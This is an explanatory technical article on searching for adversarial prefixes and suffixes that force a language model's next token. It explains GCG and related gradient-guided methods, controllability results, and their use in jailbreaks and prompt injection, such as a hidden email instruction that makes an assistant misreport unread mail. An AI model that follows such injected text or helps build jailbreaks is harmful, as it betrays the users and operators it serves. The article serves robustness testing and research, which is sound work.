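# Optimising adversarial prefixes to force the next token of an instruction-tuned language model

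## What does it mean to force a model's next token?

An adversarial prefix is a short run of tokens, placed before other text in a language model's input, that makes the model produce a token chosen in advance. Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes. A computer search finds the prefix, often by changing one token at a time and keeping the changes that make the wanted output more likely. Optimised tokens placed after the text are called an adversarial suffix, and most of the literature studies suffixes. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to pick promising token swaps. The paper placed the optimised tokens after the user's request.

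### From text to a next token

A tokeniser splits the input text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one splits into several. Tokenisers differ between models. Anthropic (2026) reports that the tokeniser introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than those of its earlier models. After tokenisation, a model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers learned in training, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An embedding could in principle be changed by a tiny amount in any direction, but someone who types text can only exchange one whole token for another.

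After the last layer the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit, as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. No token's probability reaches zero. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because the probabilities share a denominator.

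A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Dividing the logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax controls how random the draw is, and a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens, so a value of 0.1 keeps only those that make up the top 10% of the probability. The chosen token is added to the input, and the calculation runs again for the next one.

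### Instruction tuning and the chat template

A base model has been trained only to continue text from a large body of documents, and it answers questions unreliably. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples that pair an instruction with a response. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) instruction-tuned three base models that had limited ability to follow instructions, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Developers often add training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests.

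The tuned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template makes it behave like a partner in a conversation by wrapping each message in control tokens that show who is speaking. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models that are built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, but mark the user's turn differently. With the wrong markers, their performance would drop drastically. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

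The "next token" in an attack on a chat model is therefore usually the first one after that marker, where the answer begins. In a model that reasons before it answers, it may be the first token of the reasoning. The attacker's tokens come earlier, in the user's message or in a document that the model reads. Control tokens that the attacker cannot change separate them from the next token. If the attacker's tokens are a prefix, the text that follows the prefix also lies in between.

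### The problem and the loss

Given a fixed text, a target token t and a length k, the task is to find k input tokens x₁, …, xₖ that give t a higher logit than any other token in the vocabulary. The fixed text includes the template, the user's words and any system prompt (the operator's standing directions to the model). The logit gap is the logit of the target's strongest competitor minus the logit of the target. Greedy decoding produces the target once this gap falls below zero.

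Suppose a user asks whether the sky is blue and the target token is "Maple". The numbers below are invented, and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Candidate | Logit without prefix | Probability | Logit with prefix | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 87.5% | 6 | 11.4% |
| The | 7 | 11.8% | 5 | 4.2% |
| No | 4 | 0.6% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Maple | 1 | 0.03% | 8 | 83.9% |

The prefix moves the gap from 8 to −2. Greedy decoding now returns "Maple" every time, but sampling at temperature 1 would still return something else on about one attempt in six. Whether a prefix "forces" a token therefore depends on the decoding rule. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) applies the greedy standard to whole strings, counting an attack as successful when the target is the model's most likely continuation. That attack perturbs the model's internal activations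 rather than its input tokens, so it is less constrained than a typed prefix.

Success by this standard is a yes-or-no matter, which gives a search little to go on while it is still failing. Most methods therefore minimise the token-forcing loss, the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

L(x) = −log p(t | x, fixed text)

In the example, the loss falls from 8.13 to 0.18 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). A loss below 0.69 means the target token has more than half the probability, so greedy decoding will always pick it. Greedy decoding can also pick a target with less than half, if every other token is less probable.

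For a target string t₁, …, t_T, the losses of the single tokens add up, each computed as though the model had already produced the earlier ones:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, fixed text, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, uses this form and explicitly includes the system prompt and chat template in the text that the probabilities are conditioned on. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, divide the sum by the number of target tokens. For a target of fixed length, the same prefix minimises both versions, but the average is easy to misread. If nine of ten target tokens are almost certain and the tenth has a probability of 5%, the average loss is only 0.3, yet greedy decoding will probably choose a different token in the tenth position.

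The loss takes little compute because the attacker already knows the target string. The whole string can go into the model at once, and a single forward pass gives the probability of every target token. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) contrasts this with the more direct approach of generating a long answer and scoring it for toxicity, which needs a separate forward pass for each generated token and then backpropagation through all of them.

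The difficulty of the search depends heavily on the target token. Thompson and Sklar report that when Llama-3-8B is given a dangerous request, the probability that its answer starts with "Here" is 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability that it starts with "Sure" is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. These correspond to starting losses of about 12 and 32. The two openings mean much the same thing to a person, but their logits differ by about 20.

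### Three things called a prefix

The word "prefix" has at least three meanings in this literature, and Kariyappa and Suh use it in the sense meant here. In their setting, an attacker hides an instruction in a document or an email, and the adversarial prefix is the string of optimised tokens directly before that instruction. These tokens come after the user's instruction and the harmless part of the data, so they are a prefix only to the injected text. The loss is the negative log-probability of the attacker's desired response, given the user's instruction, the harmless data, the prefix and the injected instruction, in that order. Thompson and Sklar allow optimised tokens both before and after the request in some of their experiments.

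Other papers use "prefix" for the start of the model's output, the words the attack tries to make the answer begin with. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* uses the term "harmful prefix", and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses "affirmative prefix", with the example "Sure, here is". The second paper optimises a suffix, so a literature search for "prefix" can easily return work on optimised suffixes. Jailbreakers target the opening because a model that starts by agreeing often carries on, but the opening is only a stand-in for the answer they want. Zou and colleagues warn that a search aimed at the first token alone may find text that replaces the request, such as an instruction to tell a joke, which would also make "Sure" more likely.

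The third meaning comes from prefilling, in which a user writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, shows a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the answer already begun as "The best answer is (". Prefilling takes no search because the user supplies the opening tokens directly, whereas an adversarial prefix has to make the model generate them. According to Anthropic, prefilled requests return an error on several recent Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Nobody can impose that restriction on a model with open weights, since whoever runs it controls the whole token sequence.

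API users have also been able to force a token without any search, by setting a "logit bias". OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes this as a number between −100 and 100 that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. A value of 100 should make the model choose only that token. Like prefilling, this method acts on the output. An adversarial prefix is of interest because it works through the input alone, the only channel open to an ordinary user or the author of a web page.

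### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in each input embedding would affect the loss. GCG and the algorithms in *Claudini* require this access. In practice, an attacker has it when the model is open-weight or when a developer is testing its own model.

Logit access gives output scores but no gradients. Commercial services that offer it usually return log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, up to 20 per position in OpenAI's chat interface. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so an attacker can compute the logit gap from the response if the target is among those 20. In the "Sure" example above, the target would almost certainly be missing, and the attacker would have no direct measure of progress.

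With text-only access, an attacker sees only the generated words. This is now normal for the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol offer no way to turn reasoning off. Anthropic's API has no option to request log-probabilities. An attacker can still optimise a string on an open model and try it on a closed one, as Zou and colleagues did with the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

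### Why people search for such tokens

The best-known purpose is the jailbreak, in which a user tries to get an answer that the model was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party who plants instructions in material that the model will read. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, an assistant is asked to summarise unread emails, but a hidden instruction in one of them makes it report that there are no unread emails. Tests of prompt injection can use a harmless target. Kariyappa and Suh had the injected instruction ask for the word "hacked!", and *Claudini* forces "Hacked" with an optimised suffix in the part of the input reserved for untrusted data.

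Defenders run the same searches to test a model's robustness. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attack strings may fail against a string optimised with that defence in place, and *Claudini* argues that such automated attacks should be the minimum test for any new defence. To compare search algorithms, the study uses target strings of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. These strings have no meaning for a search to exploit, so a low loss reflects the quality of the optimiser.

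Optimising inputs also has uses other than attacks. Thompson and Sklar mention AutoPrompt, a forerunner of GCG that searches for prompts to elicit knowledge stored in a model, and their own earlier work on feature visualisation, which searches for inputs that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. An auditor could similarly search for inputs that produce an output the model should never give. Finding one proves that the model can produce that output, but a failed search may only mean that the optimiser was weak. Optimised tokens could also help to identify the model behind an anonymous service. If a string makes one model reply with a number chosen in advance and does not affect others, that reply is evidence that the service runs that model.

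### The size of the search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible ten-token prefixes. Testing a million of them per second would take about 10³⁹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Even changing just one token in a given prefix allows 319,990 alternatives, each of which needs its own forward pass to evaluate exactly. Zou and colleagues judged it infeasible to evaluate all single-token swaps, so they use gradients to shortlist candidates.

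The attacker needs only one prefix that works, though. Under greedy decoding, each of the 10⁴⁵ prefixes leads to exactly one next token, so if they were spread evenly over the vocabulary, about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ of them would force each token. The spread is surely uneven. With most random prefixes, the model would probably still answer a question about the sky, so we can't tell from the number of prefixes whether any of them forces "Maple".

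## Can a short prefix force any token?

A search on a real model can show whether a prefix works, which counting the possible prefixes cannot. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for prefixes of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a text, would make three open-weight models produce a chosen next token. The search nearly always worked when the target was the token that came next in the original text, but it failed more than half the time when the target could be any token in the vocabulary.

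### Reachable tokens

The study takes its terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a wanted state. Here the system is a language model with greedy decoding, the fixed text is its initial state, x₀, and the prefix is the control input, u. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u, placed before x₀, makes the model generate y immediately after x₀. The reachable set R(x₀) contains every such output, and Rᵏ(x₀) contains those reachable with a prefix of at most k tokens. Writing y into the input does not count, because the model has to generate it.

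A model would be fully controllable if every output were reachable from every initial state. Nobody can check that for all possible texts, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version. Given a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), a model is k-ε controllable if a random pair from the dataset satisfies

Pr[y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε

With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, for example, some prefix of ten tokens or fewer forces the target in at least 97% of the pairs. This property depends on both the model and the dataset, and a dataset of easy targets will give a low ε.

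Soatto and colleagues had already defined controllability for language models in *Taming AI Bots* (2023), but only for "meaningful" sentences. Bhargava and colleagues allow any sequence of tokens, including gibberish.

### The search

The search starts with one-token prefixes and tries longer ones until the target appears. For lengths of one to three tokens it uses greedy back-generation, a method that the study introduced:

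1. Put each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, directly before the fixed text. Run the model and note the probability of the target.
2. Keep the token that gave the highest probability. If the target is now the model's top choice, stop.
3. Otherwise, put each token in the vocabulary before the one just kept, and choose the best again.

The prefix therefore grows backwards, away from the text. Adding a token takes one forward pass for every entry in the vocabulary. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens by the paper's count, so a three-token prefix takes at most 196,608 passes, whereas testing every such prefix would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴. On one A100 graphics processor, adding a token took one to four minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The method needs few passes because it never revises a choice. It keeps the best single token even though that token may be a poor last token for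 a longer prefix.

If three tokens are not enough, the search switches to GCG, which can change any token in the prefix, and tries lengths of 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each attempt starts from random tokens and runs for 34 rounds of 768 candidates, or 26,112 candidates per length. Greedy back-generation tests more candidates than that to add a single token on Falcon.

### How many targets the search reached

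The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all base models. The fixed texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and in the main experiment they were 8 to 32 tokens long. The table shows the share of pairs for which the search found a prefix of at most ten tokens.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
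| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| Any token in the vocabulary, with equal chance | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the least demanding test, because a model trained on large amounts of text will often give the true next token a fair probability even without a prefix. This row uses 5,000 pairs for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second row uses 1,875 pairs for each smaller model, but they come from only 25 texts, each combined with 75 targets. For Falcon-40b there were ten texts. The last row has 616 pairs, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way.

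Longer prefixes succeeded more often. The logarithm of ε fell roughly linearly as k increased, so each extra token removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures. Nobody knows whether this trend continues beyond ten tokens. The larger Falcon model was no easier to steer than the smaller one, although the larger model's sample was small.

### Why an unlikely token may need only a short prefix

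Some of the tokens Falcon-7b had ranked least likely became its top choice with a prefix of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets that the search reached, the starting rank barely predicted how long the prefix had to be. The starting loss was also a poor predictor, except that targets with a very low loss never needed a long prefix.

Bhargava and colleagues do not explain this, but there is a plausible reason. A token's rank reflects the model's scores for one particular input, and a prefix changes the vector from which the model calculates all of those scores. A token may rank near the bottom only because it is unrelated to the text. Putting a few words about trees before the question about the sky might raise "Maple" a long way. "Yep" starts much higher, but it has to score above "Yes", and most prefixes that raise one score will also raise the other.

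The finding also covers only the targets that the search reached. The search failed on more than half of the random targets, and those may be the ones that need long prefixes. Comparing the datasets shows that likelihood is a fair guide to whether a short search will succeed, since on Falcon-7b the search reached 89% of the most likely targets and 46% of the random ones. It is still a bad guide to how many tokens a successful prefix will have.

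### A proof for one attention layer

Showing that no prefix can produce a given output takes a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer where the vectors for different tokens exchange information. For each position, the layer computes an attention score for every token. It then outputs a weighted average of each token's "value" vector, with weights proportional to the exponentiated scores. A prefix can affect the output at a position in the fixed text in two ways: it takes weight away from the text's own tokens, and it adds its own value vectors to the average.

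Suppose the wanted output at that position is the vector y*. Without a prefix, the layer's output has one part that points along y* and another part, y⊥, at right angles to it. The prefix has to get rid of y⊥ completely. According to the self-attention control theorem, no prefix of k tokens can do this if

‖y⊥‖ > k · e^α · σᵥ · M / g

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ‖y⊥‖ is the length of the unwanted part.
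- g is the sum of the exponentiated scores that the text's own tokens receive, so it measures how much weight the prefix has to compete with.
- M is the greatest length allowed for the vector of a prefix token, and σᵥ is the most that the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. Their product is the longest value vector that one prefix token can add.
- α is an upper limit on the attention score of a prefix token. It equals σ_q · σ_key · M · Mₓ / √d, where σ_q and σ_key are the maximum stretches of the query and key matrices (which produce the scores), Mₓ is the length of the longest vector in the text, and d is the number of dimensions of the key vectors.

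In an invented example, a text has 20 tokens that all have a score of 0. Since e⁰ = 1, g is 20. Let e^α be 2 and σᵥM be 1. The layer's output without a prefix is (0.3, 0.8), and the wanted output is (0.5, 0), so the unwanted part has length 0.8. The right-hand side of the inequality is 0.1 × k, which is less than 0.8 when k is seven or less, so the inequality rules out every prefix of up to seven tokens.

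With four tokens, for instance, the prefix can take at most 8/28 of the total weight. The other 20/28 stays on the text and leaves an unwanted part of 0.57, of which the prefix can cancel at most 0.29. With eight tokens, the unwanted part and the most the prefix can cancel are both 0.44, so the theorem no longer excludes the output.

The review *When control meets large language models* (2026) concludes from this bound that longer control inputs extend the reach of attention layers. The theorem does rule out fewer outputs as k grows, but it does not show that any of the remaining outputs are reachable. The inequality also implies that a larger g makes it harder to override the text. An appendix to *What's the Magic Word?* suggests that a larger g may make targets easier to reach, which contradicts the theorem.

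The result does not settle what a prefix can do to a whole language model, which has many attention layers with nonlinear steps between them. The prefix changes the text's vectors in the first layer, so the second layer does not receive the fixed input that the theorem assumes. Forcing a token also requires less than producing an exact vector, because any final vector that gives the target token the highest logit is enough.

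The bound can also be very loose, because it assumes the largest possible stretch at every step and α appears in an exponent. If α were 10 in the example, e^α would be about 22,000 and the theorem could not rule out even a single-token prefix. Bhargava and colleagues describe controllability across several layers as an open problem.

### What a failed search leaves open

The 46% for random targets is a lower bound, because a longer search or other starting tokens might have reached more of them. Even the one-token search, which tries the whole vocabulary, can miss a prefix that works. It keeps the prefix that gives the target the highest probability and checks only whether that one works. Suppose this prefix raises the target to 40%, but another next token has 50%. A different prefix might raise the target to only 30% but keep every other next token below that, so greedy decoding would choose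 the target.

There is probably no fast general test for unreachability. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of limited length, placed before a query, makes a transformer give a required answer. A proposed prompt is therefore quick to check, but no known method solves every case quickly. The result holds even for one query and greedy decoding. However, it concerns the worst case, and the proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles. The permitted prompt length also grows with the length of the answer, so the theorem does not show that single tokens are hard to force on a trained model like Falcon.

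For some tokens, a proof of unreachability is possible without searching any prefixes. A model calculates each logit by multiplying its final vector by a weight vector that belongs to the token. Suppose that the target's weight vector is itself a weighted average of the others:

wₜ = Σᵢ λᵢwᵢ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and they sum to 1

If the output layer has no bias terms, the target's logit is the same weighted average of the other logits, and an average can't be greater than the largest number in it. Greedy decoding will therefore never choose that token, whatever the input. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that also covers models with bias terms. They found such tokens in 13 of 143 translation models and in none of the seven language models they examined. Those models are older than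 Falcon, but the result makes it unlikely that this defect explains half of the random targets. A token that passes the test may still be unreachable with a ten-token prefix, because there may be no prefix that short that produces the final vector it needs.

Firmer limits exist for long target strings. With Falcon's vocabulary, there are 65,536 times as many eleven-token strings as ten-token prefixes. Each prefix has only one greedy continuation, so ten-token prefixes can force at most one in 65,536 of those strings. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound for whole transformers, in which the maximum length of the outputs a transformer can produce grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. This bound holds even if the input vectors do not correspond to real tokens.

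Experiments show a similar dependence on length. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), optimised prompts of 20 tokens forced 97.9% of targets that had 20 tokens or fewer. Success fell sharply for longer targets, possibly because the search starts from copies of the target, and a target of more than 20 tokens doesn't fit in the prompt. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) used harmless targets, such as a particular 15-digit number, which a model produced in response to 256 optimised tokens. Longer targets needed longer attacks. None of these limits rules out forcing a single token.

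### Models that can simply be asked

The base models in the experiments were continuing encyclopaedia articles, with no chat template between the prefix and the target and no instruction for the prefix to override. With an instruction-tuned model, an attacker may not need optimisation. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on 6,425 of them, so a plain request worked for about 80%. That is well above the 46% for random targets on Falcon-7b, but in this test the request was longer than ten tokens and the token could appear anywhere in the reply.

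Some of the failures occur because the token rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that the vocabulary can contain such tokens because developers usually train the tokeniser separately and on less data than the model. Such tokens may also account for some of Falcon's failures, but Bhargava and colleagues do not report testing this.

Making a chat model answer "Maple" proves little if the attacker writes the whole message and can just ask for that word. A forced token is informative when a plain request is impossible or might fail, because the prefix is too short to contain one, a long document separates the prefix from the answer, or the system prompt forbids the word. The natural baseline is an ordinary request of the same length in the same position.

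Length matters especially, because a long enough prompt can outweigh the text that follows. Yu and colleagues prove that when the prompt is much longer than the task, a transformer will, with high probability, give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token.

Later controllability research covers instruction-tuned models but measures properties of whole answers. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with ordinary requests and up to five turns of conversation. It counted an outcome as controllable if the requests could produce it from at least 90% of conversation openings. When the requests were for an even or odd number and included five worked examples, only Qwen3-4B met this standard for both. For strings of one to ten characters, Gemma3-4B did best, covering 80% of the lengths. None of the models covered the full range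 of formality without examples. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were more controllable, but the larger of the two Falcon models in the token-forcing experiments was not.

These failures do not show what an optimised prefix could achieve, because Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set by sampling requests. If there are N possible outcomes, the number of samples m must satisfy

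m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

to find, with confidence 1 − δ, every outcome that arises from at least a share p of the requests. With ten outcomes and both p and δ set to 0.05, 104 requests are enough. The method deliberately ignores anything rarer than p, and its guarantees apply only to the kind of request that the researchers sampled. If one prefix in a billion forces "Maple", a few hundred random prefixes will almost certainly miss it. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, propose controllers that observe a model while it generates and correct it as it goes. An attacker with only a prefix has no such second chance and must find the right tokens before the model starts to answer.

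## How do gradients guide the choice of tokens?

An attacker with white-box access can use a single gradient to estimate roughly how the loss would change under every possible one-token swap in the prefix, without running the model once for each swap. Search methods use these estimates to shortlist swaps, then measure the true loss for some of these and keep the best. GCG (Zou et al.) works this way, and many later methods are variations on it.

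### Estimating every swap at once

Suppose the token at one position in the prefix is u, with the embedding eᵤ. The rest of the model receives only this vector, so the loss is a smooth function of it. The gradient at that position, g, contains one number for each dimension of the embedding: the rate at which the loss changes as the embedding moves in that dimension. If these rates stayed constant all the way from eᵤ to the embedding of another token, eᵥ, the change in the loss would be the distance moved in each dimension times the rate, added up over all dimensions:

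L(v) − L(u) ≈ (eᵥ − eᵤ) · g

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. A negative value means that the swap should lower the loss and make the target token more likely.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position in the prefix. Multiplying these gradients by the table of token embeddings estimates the effect of every single-token swap. For a ten-token prefix and a vocabulary of 32,000, estimating all 319,990 swaps therefore takes little more computation than the two passes.

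Many papers write the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to the entry for v is eᵥ · g. This leaves out the term −eᵤ · g, which is the same for every replacement at a given position, so the ranking within that position doesn't change. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *TAO-Attack*, which describes a recent descendant of GCG.

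### An example with two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the estimate can go wrong. Let the current token's embedding be (0, 0) and the gradient there (−1, 0.5). There are three possible replacements. For token A, at (2, 0), the estimated change is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 0.5 = −2. Suppose that the true loss at a point (x, y) is

L = 5 − x + 0.5y + 0.4x² + 0.1y²

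| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (0, 0) | – | – | 5.0 |
| A | (2, 0) | −2.0 | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| B | (1, −1) | −1.5 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | +2.0 | 7.0 |

A has the lowest estimated loss, but B has the lowest actual loss. The squared terms make the loss surface curve, but they don't affect the gradient at (0, 0), so the estimate leaves them out. They matter more for tokens further from (0, 0), and the estimate is wrong by 1.6 for A but only 0.5 for B. The estimates are still useful because they correctly identify C as a bad choice. A search could use them to discard C, then run the model on A and B and pick B after two forward passes instead of three. The saving is far greater with a real vocabulary.

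### From single letters to whole prompts

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to fool a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved one story from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. The attack aimed to raise the loss on the correct topic, so it looked for the edit with the largest positive estimate. To change several letters, it kept a few promising sets of edits, computed a new gradient after each edit and added up the estimates. HotFlip therefore used the gradient to choose the final edits as well as to narrow down the candidates.

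Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, added tokens to a text instead of editing it. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts so that the same few tokens would work on all of them. When they put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. They used the gradient to pick several candidate tokens for each position, then compared the candidates by their actual loss on the batch. Considering more candidates per position greatly improved the results, as one would expect if the top-ranked token is often not the best.

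In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues used a similar search to find out what language models had learned in training. They looked for trigger tokens that would make BERT and RoBERTa fill in a blank in a text correctly. The method picks one trigger position, shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates on one batch of examples, and then compares them by running the model with each one on another batch. With the resulting triggers, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly without further training, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers had written by hand.

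*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, which changed the estimate itself. Earlier methods took the gradient at the current token. ARCA puts several random tokens in the position, takes a gradient at each and averages them, because a first-order estimate gets worse farther from the token where the gradient is taken. The two-dimensional example shows how this can help. The gradients at A, B and C are (0.6, 0.5), (−0.2, 0.3) and (−1.8, 0.7), which average to about (−0.47, 0.5). With this average, B scores −0.97 and A −0.93, so B now ranks first. In tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J, averaging worked better than using the current token alone, and ARCA found prompts for chosen outputs more often than AutoPrompt did.

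ARCA can also search for a prompt and an output at the same time. Changing the last output token then changes that token's probability, but the gradient with respect to its embedding is zero because no token follows it. ARCA therefore reads the probability of each possible output token directly from a forward pass and adds it to the estimate. An attack with a fixed target token doesn't need this correction.

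### One step of GCG

GCG combines AutoPrompt's shortlist with a search over all positions. Each step has five parts:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current input, and compute the gradient of the token-forcing loss at every position that may change.
2. For each of these positions, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Create B candidates. Each is a copy of the current string with one change: a random position receives a random token from its shortlist.
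4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and start the next step from there.

Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. The shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them. The whole run tests 256,000 candidates, fewer than an exhaustive search would test in a single step.

The order within a shortlist does not matter, because every token on it is equally likely to be tested. In the example above, a shortlist of two would contain A and B, and the search would choose the one with the lower measured loss. A shortlist of one would contain only A, which would still lower the loss, but by less than half as much as B.

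The current string is not among the candidates, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. This may help the search leave a string that no single swap can improve, but it also means the last string is not always the best one found.

Searching all positions at once made a large difference. In one test, Zou and colleagues tried to make models reproduce 100 harmful strings exactly, with the optimised tokens as the entire user message. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, with the same settings, succeeded on 25% and 3%. Two methods that optimise mixtures of tokens produced none of the strings on either model.

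AutoPrompt tries swaps at only one position per step, and that position may have no good swap at the time. The shared settings may also have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. With k = 256, a single position has only 256 shortlisted swaps, so a batch of 512 must contain repeats.

GCG does not depend on where the changeable tokens are, so it can search for a prefix or a suffix. To find one string that works with several requests, it adds up the gradients and losses over all of them. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the string worked on those already included.

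The loss can change too, as long as it has a gradient. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, replaces the target text with target activations inside the model. For example, adding a certain vector to a model's activations makes it answer in German, and the modified search looks for a suffix that produces nearly the same activations without adding the vector. The suffixes reproduced the effect almost perfectly for German, but less well for a vector that discourages refusals.

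### Checking that the text gives the same tokens

GCG works with token IDs, but someone who types into a chat window or writes a web page can submit only text. The tokeniser then splits that text again, and the result may differ from the sequence that the search found. For example, a candidate may contain the tokens "Map" and "le" side by side, which form "Maple" as text. If the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, the tokeniser will use that instead, making the prefix one token shorter and possibly changing its loss considerably.

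Wallace and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked GPT-2. After each replacement, they turned the trigger back into text and split it into tokens again. Their triggers were only about three to six tokens long, and the new split rarely affected the search. A stricter rule is to discard any candidate whose token sequence changes when it is turned into text and split again.

Longer strings are more likely to change when retokenised because they have more places where neighbouring tokens can merge. If the chance of a merge were 5% at each boundary (an invented figure), a string of four tokens would stay the same 86% of the time and one of 20 tokens only 38%. It is therefore better to check during the search than at the end. If the current string already retokenises correctly, a single swap usually affects only the tokens next to it, so most candidates should pass.

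The check must also include the surrounding text, because the last token of a prefix can merge with the start of the words that follow, even if the prefix alone converts back to the same tokens. Researchers who run a model themselves can skip the check by feeding in token IDs directly, but a string found that way may not work when somebody types it.

### Improving the shortlist

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that GCG needs hundreds of candidates per step because its gradient estimates are inexact. If they were exact, a shortlist of one token would be enough. Several later methods try to improve the ranking, and their published tests mostly use suffixes on harmful requests from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues compiled.

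Li, Guo and colleagues changed how the gradient travels back through the model. Each block of a transformer computes something from its input and adds the result to that input, so part of the gradient goes back through the computation and part skips it through the addition. In most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat, these two parts pointed in partly opposite directions, and the part that skipped the computation seemed to predict the effect of a token swap better. Their method, LSGM, halves the part that goes through the computation in every block.

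This change raised the share of suffixes that produced the exact target string from 54% to 72% on 100 requests. It also raised the attack success rate, as judged by the HarmBench benchmark's classifier, from 38% to 62%. When the researchers weakened the skipping part instead, both figures fell to zero. LSGM only changes which candidates the search tests. The forward pass stays the same, so the search still compares candidates by their true loss. Combining LSGM with a second technique, also borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, raised the share of exact matches to 87%.

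Another approach is to remember earlier gradients. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, rank tokens by a running average,

ḡ ← μḡ + (1 − μ)g

where μ sets how much weight the past receives, and μ = 0 gives ordinary GCG. This technique, called momentum, is common in the training of neural networks. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the stored average is (0, 1) and μ is 0.6. The new average is (−0.4, 0.8), which gives −0.8 for A and −1.2 for B, so B ranks first. A different history could just as easily have favoured A. Old gradients also belong to strings that the search has since changed, and too much weight on them can mislead it.

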